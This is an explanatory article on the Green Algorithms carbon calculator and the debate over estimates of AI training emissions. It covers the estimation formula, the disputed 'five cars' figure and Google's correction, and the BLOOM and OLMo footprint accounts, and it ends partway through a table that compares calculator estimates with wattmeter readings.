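# Green Algorithms and the carbon footprint of AI training: Loïc Lannelongue's method and the debate over the numbers

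## What does Green Algorithms calculate, and why was it built?

Green Algorithms is a free online calculator that estimates the greenhouse gas emissions of a computation. A user enters how long the computation ran, on what hardware and in which country, and the calculator returns estimates of the energy used and the carbon emitted. The computation can be a weather forecast, a genetic analysis, the training of an AI model (producing it from data) or inference (running the finished model for its users). Loïc Lannelongue, Jason Grealey and Michael Inouye launched the calculator in 2020 and described the method in full in *Green Algorithms* (2021). Other estimates of AI's carbon footprint use much the same arithmetic.

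### How the project started

At the start of 2020 Lannelongue was a computational biologist at the University of Cambridge, midway through a PhD in which he used machine learning to predict how proteins interact. In a 2023 interview for the university's *Big data's hidden cost*, he traced the project to the Australian bushfires, which he followed on the news and through Grealey, a collaborator in Melbourne, and to a study by Emma Strubell and colleagues that he had read a few months earlier. The study compared the emissions from training one AI model to those of five cars over their lifetimes. He wondered what his own work emitted. He and Grealey expected to find a calculator, type in their numbers and be done in two weeks, but he said no such tool existed.

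Lannelongue and his co-authors acknowledged in their 2021 paper that tools already existed, but they thought each was too narrow. Strubell's method required users to monitor their own power consumption. A 2019 calculator by Lacoste, Luccioni and colleagues and a 2020 tool by Henderson and colleagues covered only some kinds of hardware or cloud service, and Henderson's was a Python package. All three dealt with machine learning, so a biologist who had already run a genome study on a university cluster, in a language other than Python, had no tool for estimating its footprint.

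Lannelongue doubted at first that anyone would use the calculator. In its early months it was used a few dozen times a month, and he thinks most of those uses came from his own lab. By January 2023 it had more than 300 users a week. Lannelongue is now an Assistant Research Professor at Cambridge, and *Green Algorithms Calculator*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, places the calculator at the Cambridge Sustainable Computing Lab.

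### The formula

In the July 2026 slides *Green Algorithms, Green DiSC and GREENER principles*, Lannelongue (2026) summarizes the whole method in one formula: carbon footprint equals energy used times carbon intensity.

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a machine that draws 1,000 watts for one hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh). Carbon intensity is the grams of CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and it varies by place and time. CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, is the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming as a given mix of greenhouse gases. Lannelongue and his co-authors count carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, and compare their warming effects over 100 years.

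Most of the work lies in estimating the energy without a meter. Written out, the footprint *C*, in grams of CO2e, is:

$$C = \frac{PUE \cdot CI \cdot t}{1000} \, \left( u_c \, n_c \, P_c + P_m \, n_m \right)$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in 2021 if the user had none |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ | Running time, in hours | |
| $n_c$ | Number of processor cores; for graphics processors (GPUs), the number of GPUs | |
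| $P_c$ | Power draw of one core or GPU, in watts | The manufacturer's TDP, per core |
| $u_c$ | Usage factor: the share of the processor's capacity that the computation uses, from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| $n_m$ | Memory available, in gigabytes (GB) | |
| $P_m$ | Power draw of memory, in watts per GB | 0.3725 |
| $PUE$ | Power usage effectiveness: the data centre's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses | 1.67 (world average) |
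| $CI$ | Carbon intensity, in grams of CO2e per kWh | 475 (world average) |
| $1000$ | Divisor that converts watt-hours to kilowatt-hours | |

The terms in brackets give the power drawn by the machine itself, processors plus memory. Multiplying by the running time gives energy. PUE then adds the overhead from cooling, lighting and losses in power delivery. At a PUE of 1.67, every kilowatt-hour of computing requires another 0.67 kWh of overhead. The calculator uses a PUE of 1 for laptops and desktops only because nobody can say how much overhead to attribute to one task, and the authors warn that this value doesn't mean the machines are efficient.

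Thermal design power (TDP) is the manufacturer's heat rating for a chip, in watts. Engineers use it to determine how much heat the cooling has to remove. Because a chip turns nearly all its electricity into heat, TDP also serves as an estimate of power draw, though it can be far off. Lannelongue and colleagues note that real consumption can reach double the TDP when a processor runs two threads on each core.

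The formula's memory term counts the gigabytes available, not the gigabytes used, because memory draws almost the same power whether or not a program fills it. A request for 29 GB adds 10.8 watts, about the same as one core of a common desktop processor, even if the program uses only a tenth of that memory.

Little of this was new, and the authors acknowledge that their formula resembles those of Strubell and Lacoste. They added the power draw per core and per gigabyte, and the usage factor. These let a user estimate a finished job's footprint from its settings and running time, without monitoring software. Other programmers have since adopted the formula. Nextflow's *CO₂e calculation* describes its use in an add-on for a system that runs long chains of scientific tasks.

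Arne Tarara (2022) of Green Coding Berlin called the formula "very basic" in a post to a mailing list of the free-software project KDE, also titled *Green Algorithms*. He objected that it calculates processor energy as just TDP times usage, and that the method assumes 100% usage when the actual figure is unknown. He also doubted that the usage readings were fine-grained enough for short tasks, though he granted that this matters less for a 79-hour job. The objection is fair, especially for the desktop programs that KDE's developers write. For a training run that keeps its processors busy for days, the assumption of full usage is much closer to the truth.

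The formula also helps users decide how to run a job. Spreading a computation over more cores shortens $t$ and raises $n_c$, so the footprint falls only if the time saved outweighs the extra cores. Lannelongue and his colleagues applied the calculator to published timings of a particle physics simulation. Up to 15 cores, adding more reduced both time and emissions. Going from 15 cores to 60 halved the running time but doubled emissions, from 238 to 481 grams.

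### The defaults now

Adrien Taudière's *ga_footprint*, a package for the statistical language R that copies its defaults from version 2.2 of the calculator, still uses the 2021 values: a PUE of 1.67, a world carbon intensity of 475 grams and 0.3725 watts per gigabyte of memory.

Version 3.0 of the calculator later updated the default PUE to a "2024 estimate", according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Green Algorithms*, which don't give the number. Version 3.1, from 2026, took its carbon intensities from the 2024 data of Electricity Maps, a provider of grid data, and let users enter their own. Before that, the intensities dated mostly from 2020, because the earlier supplier had changed its terms of use. The usage factor still defaults to 1 for users who can't find theirs, according to the project's current instructions in Ecosyste.ms' *Green Algorithms*.

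Both world averages have fallen since the paper. The Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average PUE of 1.52 among the operators it surveyed, or 1.36 when weighted by facility size. The best operators have far lower averages. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives 1.09 for the company's own fleet in 2024. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts the world average carbon intensity of electricity at 435 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2025, counting only CO2. The same job entered in 2021 and today will therefore give different answers, so anyone reporting a footprint should name the version of the calculator they used.

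### A worked example: BERT

BERT is a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, and many later systems built on it. For their estimate, Lannelongue and colleagues took the running time and hardware from Strubell's study: 79 hours on 64 Tesla V100 GPUs, with a usage factor of 62.7%. They published a footprint of 754,407 grams of CO2e. The steps are:

- Computing energy: 79 h × 64 GPUs × 300 W × 0.627 ≈ 951 kWh
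- With data centre overhead: 951 kWh × 1.67 ≈ 1,588 kWh
- Emissions: 1,588 kWh × 475 g ≈ 754 kg of CO2e

Two of the inputs are inferences. The authors don't state the 300 watts per GPU beside their result, or say that they left memory out. But with these values the formula returns their published figure to the gram, so the authors very probably used them. Leaving memory out makes little difference here, because each 100 GB would have added about 2.3 kg.

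The other inputs affect the estimate more. With the default usage factor of 1 instead of 62.7%, it would have been about 1,203 kg. Keeping 62.7% but using recent world averages for power usage effectiveness (1.52) and carbon intensity (435 grams of CO2e per kWh) lowers it from 754 kg to about 629 kg. The authors compare the original 754 kg to driving 4,311 km in a European car.

### Counting the runs nobody reports

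All of that is for one training run, but researchers rarely run anything just once. They test settings, fix bugs, run out of memory and start again. Green Algorithms accounts for this with the pragmatic scaling factor, a multiplier for the number of times a computation is run in practice, including tuning and failed attempts. Under the calculator's current instructions, which use the name "multiplicative factor", users estimate how many full runs it takes to get results they are happy with.

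For BERT, the authors chose a multiplier of 100, which they called conservative because tuning a machine learning model can take hundreds or thousands of runs. This raised the estimate from 754 kg to about 75 tonnes.

About 99% of the 75 tonnes comes from multiplying by a hundred BERT runs, a round number that nobody had counted. The calculation also treats each run as a full-length training, though developers often test settings on shorter or smaller runs. In the Green Algorithms physics example, a simulation of radiation damage to DNA, the factor was 11 because the original researchers had tested 11 energy levels, and it raised the footprint from 49 kg to 544 kg. That factor deserves far more trust than the BERT one because it is based on a count. I would read the 75 tonnes as an illustration of how much tuning could matter.

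Leaving the factor out is no safer, because it assumes the model worked the first time. Version 3.0 of the calculator added a better option, a view for AI with separate fields for retraining and for research and development experiments. Another is Nextflow's add-on, which replaces part of the guess with a record by summing the footprints of all the tasks in a pipeline run, including failed ones.

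### Why location matters so much

The formula multiplies everything else by carbon intensity, which varies more than any other property of a data centre. In the 2021 paper's data, it ranges from 12 grams per kilowatt-hour in Switzerland, where hydropower dominates, to 880 in Australia, which relied mainly on coal and gas. (An earlier preprint, Lannelongue, Grealey and Inouye's *Green Algorithms* (2020), gave 19 grams for Switzerland.) BERT's 1,588 kWh would have a footprint of 19 kg on the Swiss grid and 1.4 tonnes on the Australian grid.

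A more efficient data centre can still cause higher emissions if its electricity is more carbon-intensive. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts planned to move its supercomputing from Reading, where the PUE was 1.45, to a new data centre in Bologna with a PUE of 1.27. But Italy's carbon intensity was 33% higher than Britain's. Lannelongue and colleagues estimated that emissions from a day's forecasts would rise from 299 kg of CO2e to 350 kg, unless the new site bought cleaner power than the rest of the country.

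National averages also hide changes in carbon intensity during the day. South Australia's could range from 112 to 592 grams within one day, depending on how much coal power it imported from the neighbouring state of Victoria. A short job could therefore emit five times as much at one hour as at another, but a calculator that uses yearly averages would give the same figure for both.

Moving a job to cut emissions raises a subtler problem. The figures above are average carbon intensities, meaning the total emissions from a grid's electricity divided by the amount of electricity. But when an unexpected job adds demand, one particular plant has to raise its output, rather than every power station supplying a little more. That plant's emissions per kilowatt-hour are the marginal carbon intensity. Grid operators use wind and solar first because they cost little to run, so the plant with spare capacity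 usually burns gas or another fossil fuel. The marginal intensity therefore tends to be higher than the average.

The authors recommend using the marginal carbon intensity for a one-off move, if it is available, and the average for a permanent one, because utilities plan for permanent demand. The marginal figure changes by the hour and is hard to estimate, so the calculator uses averages, which the authors call a practical lower bound. The averages are a lower bound on the emissions at each site, but not on the saving from moving a job between sites. If a gas plant would meet the extra demand in both countries, moving the job saves very little, however far apart the two averages are.

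### What the authors left out

The calculator covers only the operational emissions of a single task, which come from producing the electricity that runs the computers. It leaves out emissions from maintaining power plants and embodied emissions, which come from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware. Lannelongue and colleagues wrote that including such things is "impractical at scale and would greatly reduce who can use the method." Biologists know how long a job ran and on how many cores, but almost none know how much manufacturing those cores emitted or what share of that to assign to one analysis.

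Green Algorithms leaves out some components because they use little power. Lannelongue and his colleagues put storage at about 0.001 watts per gigabyte, hundreds of times less than memory, and treat a server's motherboard as negligible. They concede that storage is a significant part of a data centre's total electricity use, and that projects with large databases should account for it separately.

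The formula also has no term for idle power, which a processor draws when it is switched on but not computing. If the usage factor is zero, the processor's share of the estimated footprint is zero, even though a real GPU keeps drawing electricity while it waits for its next job. Leaving out idle power is reasonable when estimating the footprint of a single completed task. But if a research group kept a cluster switched on all year to train one model, the estimate would cover only the hours of training.

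## Why did estimates of the same AI training differ so much?

Most estimates of training emissions use nearly the same formula as Green Algorithms, but developers often publish only some of the inputs. Outsiders have to guess the rest, and because the formula multiplies the inputs together, a few wrong guesses can make the estimate much too high or too low. This happened to the best-known estimate in the field, which prompted Lannelongue to start his project.

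### Where "five cars" came from

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum wanted to show language researchers the financial cost and carbon emissions of their models. They trained each model for up to a day on their own hardware, usually a single GPU, and repeatedly measured the power drawn by the GPU and main processor. They then scaled up these readings using the number of GPUs and full training time reported in the original papers. Finally, they applied a PUE of 1.58, the world average for 2018, and the US average of 0.954 pounds (433 grams) of CO2 per kilowatt-hour.

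This method gave an estimate of 1,438 pounds of CO2e (652 kg) for training BERT and 192 pounds (87 kg) for the large version of the Transformer, a 2017 translation model whose design underlies today's language models. The highest estimate, 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes), was for a neural architecture search, in which a computer trains and compares thousands of candidate designs to find a better model. Google researchers had run this search to improve on the Transformer and named the result the Evolved Transformer.

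An average American car emits 126,000 pounds over its lifetime, including fuel, so the search emitted as much as five cars. Training the large Transformer once emitted about 1/650 as much as one car. But the study's summary table listed both under the heading "Training one model", and one of its authors posted the table on Twitter. In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, including Strubell, describe how the tweet spread and how the press turned the figure into the footprint of training AI models in general. They also checked 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use and found that 9% repeated the claim that training a language model emits as much as five cars. Even a sceptical article, CleanTechnica's *No, Machine Learning Does Not Have A Huge Carbon Debt* (2019), treated the 626,155 pounds as the emissions from training and optimizing one model.

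Another large figure in the 2019 study gets less attention but rests on better evidence. Strubell and colleagues examined the logs of a model they had built to analyse sentence structure. A single training run emitted 39 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent. Developing the model took 4,789 training jobs over about six months and emitted 78,468 pounds (36 tonnes), roughly 2,000 times as much. In Green Algorithms, this multiple is called the pragmatic scaling factor, and here it comes from job records rather than a guess.

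### Google's correction

In April 2021, nine researchers from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, recalculated the search's emissions in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021). The nine included everyone who had written the original search paper, so they knew what had run, where and on which chips. They put the search at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the estimate of 284 tonnes.

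Both sides agree that the search took 979 million training steps. In each step, a model processes a batch of examples and updates its parameters. Strubell and colleagues estimated the computing time per step from the large Transformer, which took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight P100 GPUs. In effect, they counted the search as 3,263 full trainings of the large Transformer.

To save time and money, Google's researchers compared the candidate designs on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the winners. The task used the small version of the Transformer, so each step needed 2.3 times less computing. It also used batches one-eighth the size, which fit on one GPU instead of eight. The 2019 estimate didn't account for these two differences, which made it 18.7 times too high even for an average organisation with ordinary GPUs. The rest of the gap comes from Google's own equipment,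 mainly its TPUs, chips that the company designs for AI.

| Correction | Divides the estimate by | Result, tonnes of CO2e |
|---|---|---|
| Strubell and colleagues' estimate | | 284 |
| Small Transformer, not large | 2.3 | 122 |
| Smaller batches, so one GPU, not eight | 8 | 15.2 |
| TPUs, not P100 GPUs | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| PUE of 1.10, not 1.58 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Georgia's grid (431 g per kWh), not the US average (433 g) | 1.0 | 3.2 |

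Location explains none of the factor of 88, as the last row shows, because the search ran in Georgia, on a grid about as carbon-intensive as the US average. This is surprising, because people often attribute the gap to Google's clean electricity. Patterson also stressed geography when the paper came out, telling Kahn (2021), in *A.I.’s carbon footprint is big, but easy to reduce, Google researchers say*, that "Location made such a big difference." Location could still reduce Google's future emissions. Patterson and colleagues calculate that rerunning the search in Iowa would emit 0.6 tonnes, after subtracting the clean energy that Google buys on the same grid in the same hour.

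The correction also keeps a power figure from the 2019 study that was probably too low. Strubell and colleagues estimated that each P100 drew 189 watts, including its share of the processor and memory. Patterson and colleagues measured an average of 271 watts, counting everything in the rack, and suggested that the earlier software readings may have had sampling problems. At 271 watts, running the search at an average organisation would have emitted about 22 tonnes instead of 15, and the 2019 figure would be 13 times too high instead of 18.7.

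Patterson and colleagues also objected to how people used the number. Developers can reuse the design a search finds, so the search's footprint shouldn't be attributed to each model trained afterwards. Google Research's *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* puts the search's emissions at about 1,300 times those of training the model it found. The 2021 paper adds that using the Evolved Transformer in a later chatbot, Meena, saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search had produced. This saving is less certain than the correction because it assumes that Google would otherwise have trained an equally good Meena on the older design, despite the higher emissions.

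### Could outsiders have done better?

In a Twitter thread replying to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division and a co-author of the correction, Strubell called Google's figures "technically more correct", but said this was mainly because they drew on proprietary information, such as the carbon intensity of Google's data centres. Strubell also objected to senior researchers repeatedly bringing up an old error by someone who had been a graduate student at the time. On a podcast, Bender and Hanna's *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models* (2023), Strubell added that the 2019 paper left the carbon figures for TPUs blank because Google had published no power data, and that it labelled the 284 tonnes as an estimate for P100 GPUs.

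This defence holds for only part of the correction. Nobody outside Google could have known how much power its TPUs drew or which data centre had run the search, but those unknowns account for a factor of less than 5. The factor of 18.7 came from the small model and the small batches, and the search paper had described both.

The 2019 table also contained a clue. It listed the search as taking 32,623 hours on one TPU, which was almost exactly right, or 274,120 hours on eight P100s. Both figures could be true only if one TPU did the work of 67 P100s, but by Google's later figures it did the work of 3.6.

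Still, the mistake was easy to make. Patterson and colleagues concede that the details were scattered over several subsections of the search paper, and they credit Strubell's team with "considerable effort". They also thank Strubell for suggesting that they add data on five large models. Both sides agreed that developers should publish energy and emissions figures themselves, and an energy figure in the search paper would have prevented this dispute.

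### How Green Algorithms compares

The Green Algorithms estimate for BERT, 754 kg, is 16% higher than Strubell's 652 kg. Nearly all of the difference comes from using higher averages for two inputs. A PUE of 1.67 instead of 1.58 adds 6%, and a carbon intensity of 475 grams per kilowatt-hour instead of 433 adds another 10%.

With its usage factor of 62.7%, Green Algorithms has the 64 GPUs drawing 12,038 watts, almost the same as Strubell's figure of 12,042 watts for the whole system. The 2019 paper never mentions a usage factor, so Lannelongue and colleagues very probably worked theirs out from its power figure. The closeness of the two results is therefore not a sign that both are right, since any error in that figure would affect both. The figure may well be too low. It implies 188 watts per GPU, while GPUs of the same type in Patterson and colleagues' data averaged 325 watts on other language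 models. At 325 watts, Strubell's BERT estimate would rise from 652 kg to about 1.1 tonnes.

Google's chatbot Meena is a better test, because Lannelongue and colleagues estimated its footprint from public information before Google released its own numbers. They used a published estimate of 288 kilowatts for the TPU cluster that trained it, assumed the cluster ran at full power for 30 days, and applied the world averages.

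| | Green Algorithms | Patterson and colleagues | Effect on the Green Algorithms estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the machines | 288 kW | 296 kW (1,024 chips at 289 W) | −3% |
| Training time | 30 days | 30 days | none |
| PUE | 1.67 | 1.09 | +53% |
| Carbon intensity | 475 g per kWh | 415 g per kWh | +14% |
| **Energy** | **346 MWh** | **232 MWh** | **+49%** |
| **Emissions** | **164 tonnes** | **96 tonnes** | **+71%** |

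More than four-fifths of the 68-tonne gap comes from assuming an average PUE for one of the world's most efficient data centre operators. Using Google's actual PUE lowers the estimate from 164 tonnes to 107. Then using the actual carbon intensity lowers it to 94, and using the measured chip power raises it to 96.

The power figure was close partly because Lannelongue and colleagues had an estimate for the whole cluster. If they had used the chips' TDP, as the calculator normally does, they would have entered 450 watts per chip instead of the 289 that Google measured, and the result would have been about 263 tonnes. TDP works better for GPUs because, as Patterson and colleagues explain, GPUs can adjust their speed and voltage to run close to their rated power, which the TPUs of that time could not do.

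They also tried the online calculator on the models in their paper. Its estimates ranged from 0.91 to 2.42 times their own and were on average 48% too high (geometric mean). With Google Cloud in Virginia selected, it estimated 85 tonnes for Meena instead of the published 164. That is 0.88 times Google's figure, slightly outside the range they report, and they don't explain why. Even so, choosing the right provider and a nearby region removed most of the error.

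The Green Algorithms paper also helped to keep the old search estimate in circulation. In the introduction, Lannelongue and colleagues cite Strubell for the claim that designing and training translation engines can emit between 0.6 and 280 tonnes. They can hardly be blamed for the upper figure, since their paper appeared on 2 May 2021, only eleven days after Google's correction, and they at least acknowledge the search by writing "designing". The lower figure seems to be for BERT, which is not a translation engine. The two ordinary translation models in Strubell's study came to 12 kg and 87 kg.

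### Is training's footprint shrinking?

The debate then moved from a single estimate to the trend in emissions. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) predicted that total emissions from training would level off and then fall within the decade if everyone in the field adopted four practices: using more efficient models, chips built for AI, cloud data centres, and locations with clean electricity.

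They gave two examples. By 2021, a developer using Google's newest model design and chips in a low-carbon location could train a model as good as the 2017 Transformer with 83 times less energy and 747 times less carbon. Google's GLaM, a language model that uses only a small part of its network for each word, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 and took 2.8 times less energy to train. Its training also ran on a grid about five times cleaner, so it emitted about 14 times less carbon.

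They also reported that machine learning used between 10% and 15% of Google's energy during one week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021. They took this stable share as a strong sign that AI's energy use was not skyrocketing. But by the two papers' own figures, Google's total consumption rose from 12.2 terawatt-hours in 2019 to 15.4 in 2020. At a constant share, machine learning would have used 26% more energy in 2020 than in 2019.

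Strubell cites the paper for its measurements but rejects the prediction in its title. On Bender and Hanna's podcast, Strubell argued that the authors had ignored Jevons paradox: when something takes fewer resources to do, people may do so much more of it that total consumption rises. The worked examples don't resolve this objection, because they compare the resources needed to reach the same quality at two dates, or compare a single pair of models, while the prediction depends on how much training developers choose to do.

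Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, estimated the footprints of 234 notable AI models, those with enough information in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. For 131 of these they multiplied the reported training time by the number of chips. For the other 103 they divided the total computation by 27% of the chips' peak speed, the share they assumed chips reach in practice. They then multiplied the hours by the chips' thermal design power (TDP), added data centre overhead and the manufacture of the hardware, and applied the average carbon intensity of the developer's country. Lannelongue's connection to this dispute is slight. The three researchers thank him for discussions about how to frame the experiments.

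Morand and colleagues found that the energy and emissions of training a model grew exponentially between 2013 and 2025. Chips became far more efficient over that time, but the models trained on the most efficient chips also tended to use the most energy. Emissions per model still rose when the researchers assumed that the carbon intensity of electricity had fallen by 25% a year from 2019 onwards.

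The researchers' individual estimates are rough. They put the language model BLOOM at 220 tonnes, compared with 50 to 80 in earlier work, because they assumed the wrong electricity source. Release date explains only about a third of the variation in emissions, since developers still train many small models. A correlation between efficient chips and large training runs also doesn't prove that the efficiency caused the growth. But errors of this size matter little to the overall trend, because the largest footprints have grown more than a hundredfold.

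Emissions from training leading models have risen quickly. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, from 2020, emitted 552 tonnes. According to Luccioni and colleagues, Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, which is 40 times the "five cars" figure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates 72,816 tonnes for xAI's Grok 4, a model from 2025. An ordinary training run for a leading model now emits far more than even the mistaken estimate for the search.

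Patterson and colleagues were right that efficiency would keep improving. Their prediction could still come true by 2030, but the evidence so far is strongly against it, because developers have used the efficiency gains to build larger models.

Estimates for the same model still disagree, though by much less than a factor of 88. For GPT-4, Morand and colleagues calculate about 15,000 tonnes, or 12,000 excluding hardware manufacturing. The 2025 edition of Stanford's index gave 5,184 tonnes, according to Outlook Business' *Training Latest AI Models Emits 250x More Carbon Than an Average American*. For Grok 4, AlgeriaTech reports an Epoch AI estimate of about 154,000 tonnes, more than double Stanford's figure for that model.

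## What does a training estimate miss?

Most of the estimates compared so far cover only the electricity for a single training run. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) tried to count more in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and BLOOM has 176 billion of them. More than a thousand researchers took part in BigScience, the year-long project that built BLOOM and trained it on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France. Luccioni and her colleagues could measure the supercomputer's power and count the hours of everything the project had run on it, which outsiders can rarely do.

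### From GPU-hours to tonnes

The final training run kept about 384 GPUs busy for 118 days. Luccioni and colleagues multiplied the GPU-hours by the chip's TDP of 400 watts, and then by the carbon intensity of French electricity, which is low because France relies mainly on nuclear power:

- Energy: 1,082,990 GPU-hours × 400 W ≈ 433,196 kWh
- Emissions: 433,196 kWh × 57 g ≈ 24.7 tonnes of CO2e

This is the Green Algorithms formula with a usage factor of 1, a PUE of 1 and no term for memory. Assuming full usage was reasonable because the researchers saw the GPUs running at close to 100%. They left out the main processors, which use about one-fortieth as much energy as the GPUs.

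An outsider who knew the 433 MWh figure but not where the computers were would have estimated 344 tonnes using the 2021 defaults of Green Algorithms (a PUE of 1.67 and 475 grams per kilowatt-hour). That is 14 times the published figure. Carbon intensity alone accounts for a factor of 8.3, so knowing the country would have removed most of the error. The 220 tonnes that Morand and colleagues calculated for BLOOM is too high for the same reason.

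In *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on their own language model, Meta's researchers recalculated other models' emissions at the US average of 385 grams per kilowatt-hour, to compare them as if one data centre had trained them all. At that intensity, their energy figure for BLOOM gives about 182 tonnes. This is a fair way to compare how much energy models need, but it isn't what BLOOM emitted. Actual emissions can also hide differences in energy use. BLOOM took a third more energy to train than OPT, a Meta model of almost the same size, but emitted 25 tonnes compared with OPT's 70.

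### Idle power and manufacturing

To find out what the TDP calculation left out, Luccioni and colleagues measured the power drawn by the part of Jean Zay that trained BLOOM. It drew 27 kilowatts with the servers off but the network, storage and cooling on. Switching on the servers without giving them any work added 64 kilowatts, and training BLOOM added another 109, a little over half of the 200-kilowatt total.

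| Source of emissions | Tonnes of CO2e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Running the training code (GPU-hours × TDP) | 24.69 | 48.9% |
| Idle power | 14.6 | 28.9% |
| Embodied emissions | 11.2 | 22.2% |
| **Total** | **50.5** | **100%** |

The idle figure is probably too high. Luccioni and colleagues scaled it up from the 433 MWh, but a chip's TDP already includes the power it would draw while idle, so their sum counts some of that power twice. At the 200 kilowatts they measured, the whole run would use about 565 MWh, or 32 tonnes, compared with 39 tonnes for their two electricity rows combined. The 32 tonnes is still 30% more than the GPU calculation gives.

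"Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM" relies on borrowed figures for embodied emissions. It uses 2,500 kg of CO2e per server, taken from a similar model by the same manufacturer, and 150 kg per GPU, an outside estimate it describes as a lower bound. It spreads these emissions over six years of use at 85% occupancy and assigns BLOOM a share based on the hours it used. It leaves out network switches and cooling equipment because nobody had the data.

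NVIDIA (2025), which makes the GPUs, has since published a third-party-verified carbon footprint for its newer H100 boards. Climatiq, a carbon data provider, lists it as 1,312 kg for a board with eight GPUs, or 164 kg per GPU. BLOOM was trained on the older A100, whose footprint may differ, but the estimate of 150 kg per GPU now looks reasonable. The server figure is still a stand-in, and it matters more because servers account for two-thirds of BLOOM's embodied emissions.

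The 22% share for hardware also depends as much on France's clean grid as on the servers. If BLOOM had used the same amount of electricity at 475 grams per kilowatt-hour, manufacturing would have been about 3% of the total. Green Algorithms leaves manufacturing out, so its estimates miss a larger share of emissions on a clean grid than on a coal-heavy one.

### The runs before the final one

BLOOM's final run produced only 37% of the 66 tonnes emitted by all of BigScience's computing, before counting idle power and hardware manufacturing. Most of the rest came from smaller models the team trained to settle on a design, including one with 104 billion parameters that emitted 15 tonnes. With idle power and hardware included, Luccioni and colleagues put the project at 124 tonnes. The figures they give for each part add up to about 140, apparently because they added the project's overheads to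 the final run's 50.5 tonnes instead of the project's 66.

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models openly, have since kept similar accounts. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers OLMo, a series of models with up to 13 billion parameters, and logs 813 development runs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) does the same for Olmo 3, which has up to 32 billion parameters and includes "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering.

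| Project | Final runs, tonnes | Development runs, tonnes | Both, as a multiple of the final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 24.7 | 41.6 | 2.7 |
| OLMo (2025) | 312 | 159 | 1.5 |
| Olmo 3 (2026) | 647 | 2,757 | 5.3 |

The last column gives each project's pragmatic scaling factor. All three values are far below the 100 that Lannelongue and colleagues chose for BERT and the roughly 2,000 in Strubell's logs. Model size probably explains much of the gap. Developers can repeat a small training run thousands of times, but they tune a 176-billion-parameter model by experimenting on smaller versions rather than training it a hundred times. The factor also depends on what counts as development. BigScience released some of its intermediate models, and their footprints should arguably be counted separately.

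The increase from 1.5 to 5.3 comes largely from the stages after the main training. Olmo 3 went through several, each with its own settings to test, and development took over 91% of the computing in every one, compared with 68.5% in the main training stage. Morrison and colleagues also cite an estimate by Denain and Wu of Epoch AI, based on financial disclosures, that final runs account for 10% to 23% of research computing costs at three large AI companies. If that is right, most published training footprints cover less than a quarter of the computing behind the model.

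The full total for Olmo 3 is 4,251 tonnes, including 675 for generating training data and 172 for hardware. The researchers call this roughly eight times their 2025 total of 493 tonnes and attribute the growth to larger models and a more complex process. Part of the growth also comes from a change in method. In 2025 they counted only the GPUs' power and the data centre's overhead, but in 2026 they also multiplied by 1.74 to cover the rest of the servers and the network. Without that factor, the Olmo 3 total would be about 2,500 tonnes, five times the 2025 total.

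### Running the model, and water

Luccioni and colleagues also put BLOOM online for 18 days, on 16 GPUs in a Google data centre in the central United States. The model answered 230,768 requests and used 914 kWh. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, reports emissions of about 20 kg a day. Roughly three-quarters of the electricity went to keeping the model loaded, whether or not anyone was using it.

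At that rate, the test would have taken 23 years to use as much electricity as the final training run, but only about three and a half years to emit as much carbon, because it ran on an American grid seven times as carbon-intensive as the French grid used for training. The training emissions in this comparison exclude idle power and hardware. A few hundred requests an hour is very light traffic, so neither figure is much use for judging a popular chatbot. The 2025 OLMo study simulated busier use and found that a 7-billion-parameter model would have to answer between 1 billion and 21 billion requests to match its training emissions, depending on how many it handled at once.

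Carbon calculators leave out water. Morrison and colleagues estimate Olmo 3's water consumption at 15.9 million litres, nearly all of it at the power stations, since the data centre recirculates its cooling water. Carbon emissions are a poor guide to water use. The OLMo researchers trained their 13-billion-parameter model in Iowa and the others in Texas, on grids with almost the same carbon intensity, but generating a kilowatt-hour consumed 3.1 litres of water in Iowa and 1.29 in Texas. The 13-billion model emitted about twice as much carbon as the newest 7-billion one but consumed more than four times as much water.

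### Green Algorithms against a power meter

These omissions all concern what an estimate covers. Lannelongue also helped test whether the calculator estimates electricity use accurately for the runs it does cover. Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue (2023), in *How to Estimate Carbon Footprint When Training Deep Learning Models*, compared seven tools while training two small image-processing networks. One learned to recognise handwritten digits in about a minute, and the other learned to remove noise from photographs, which took one to three hours on most of the machines. The study used five computing setups, three of which had wattmeters, which measure all the electricity a machine draws.

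For the longer task, the results in kilowatt-hours, without data centre overhead, were:

| Machine | Wattmeter | Green Algorithms | CodeCarbon | GPU usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster node, eight GPUs | 2.10 | 1.15 | 1.69 | 14% |
| Laboratory server, three GPUs | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 35% |
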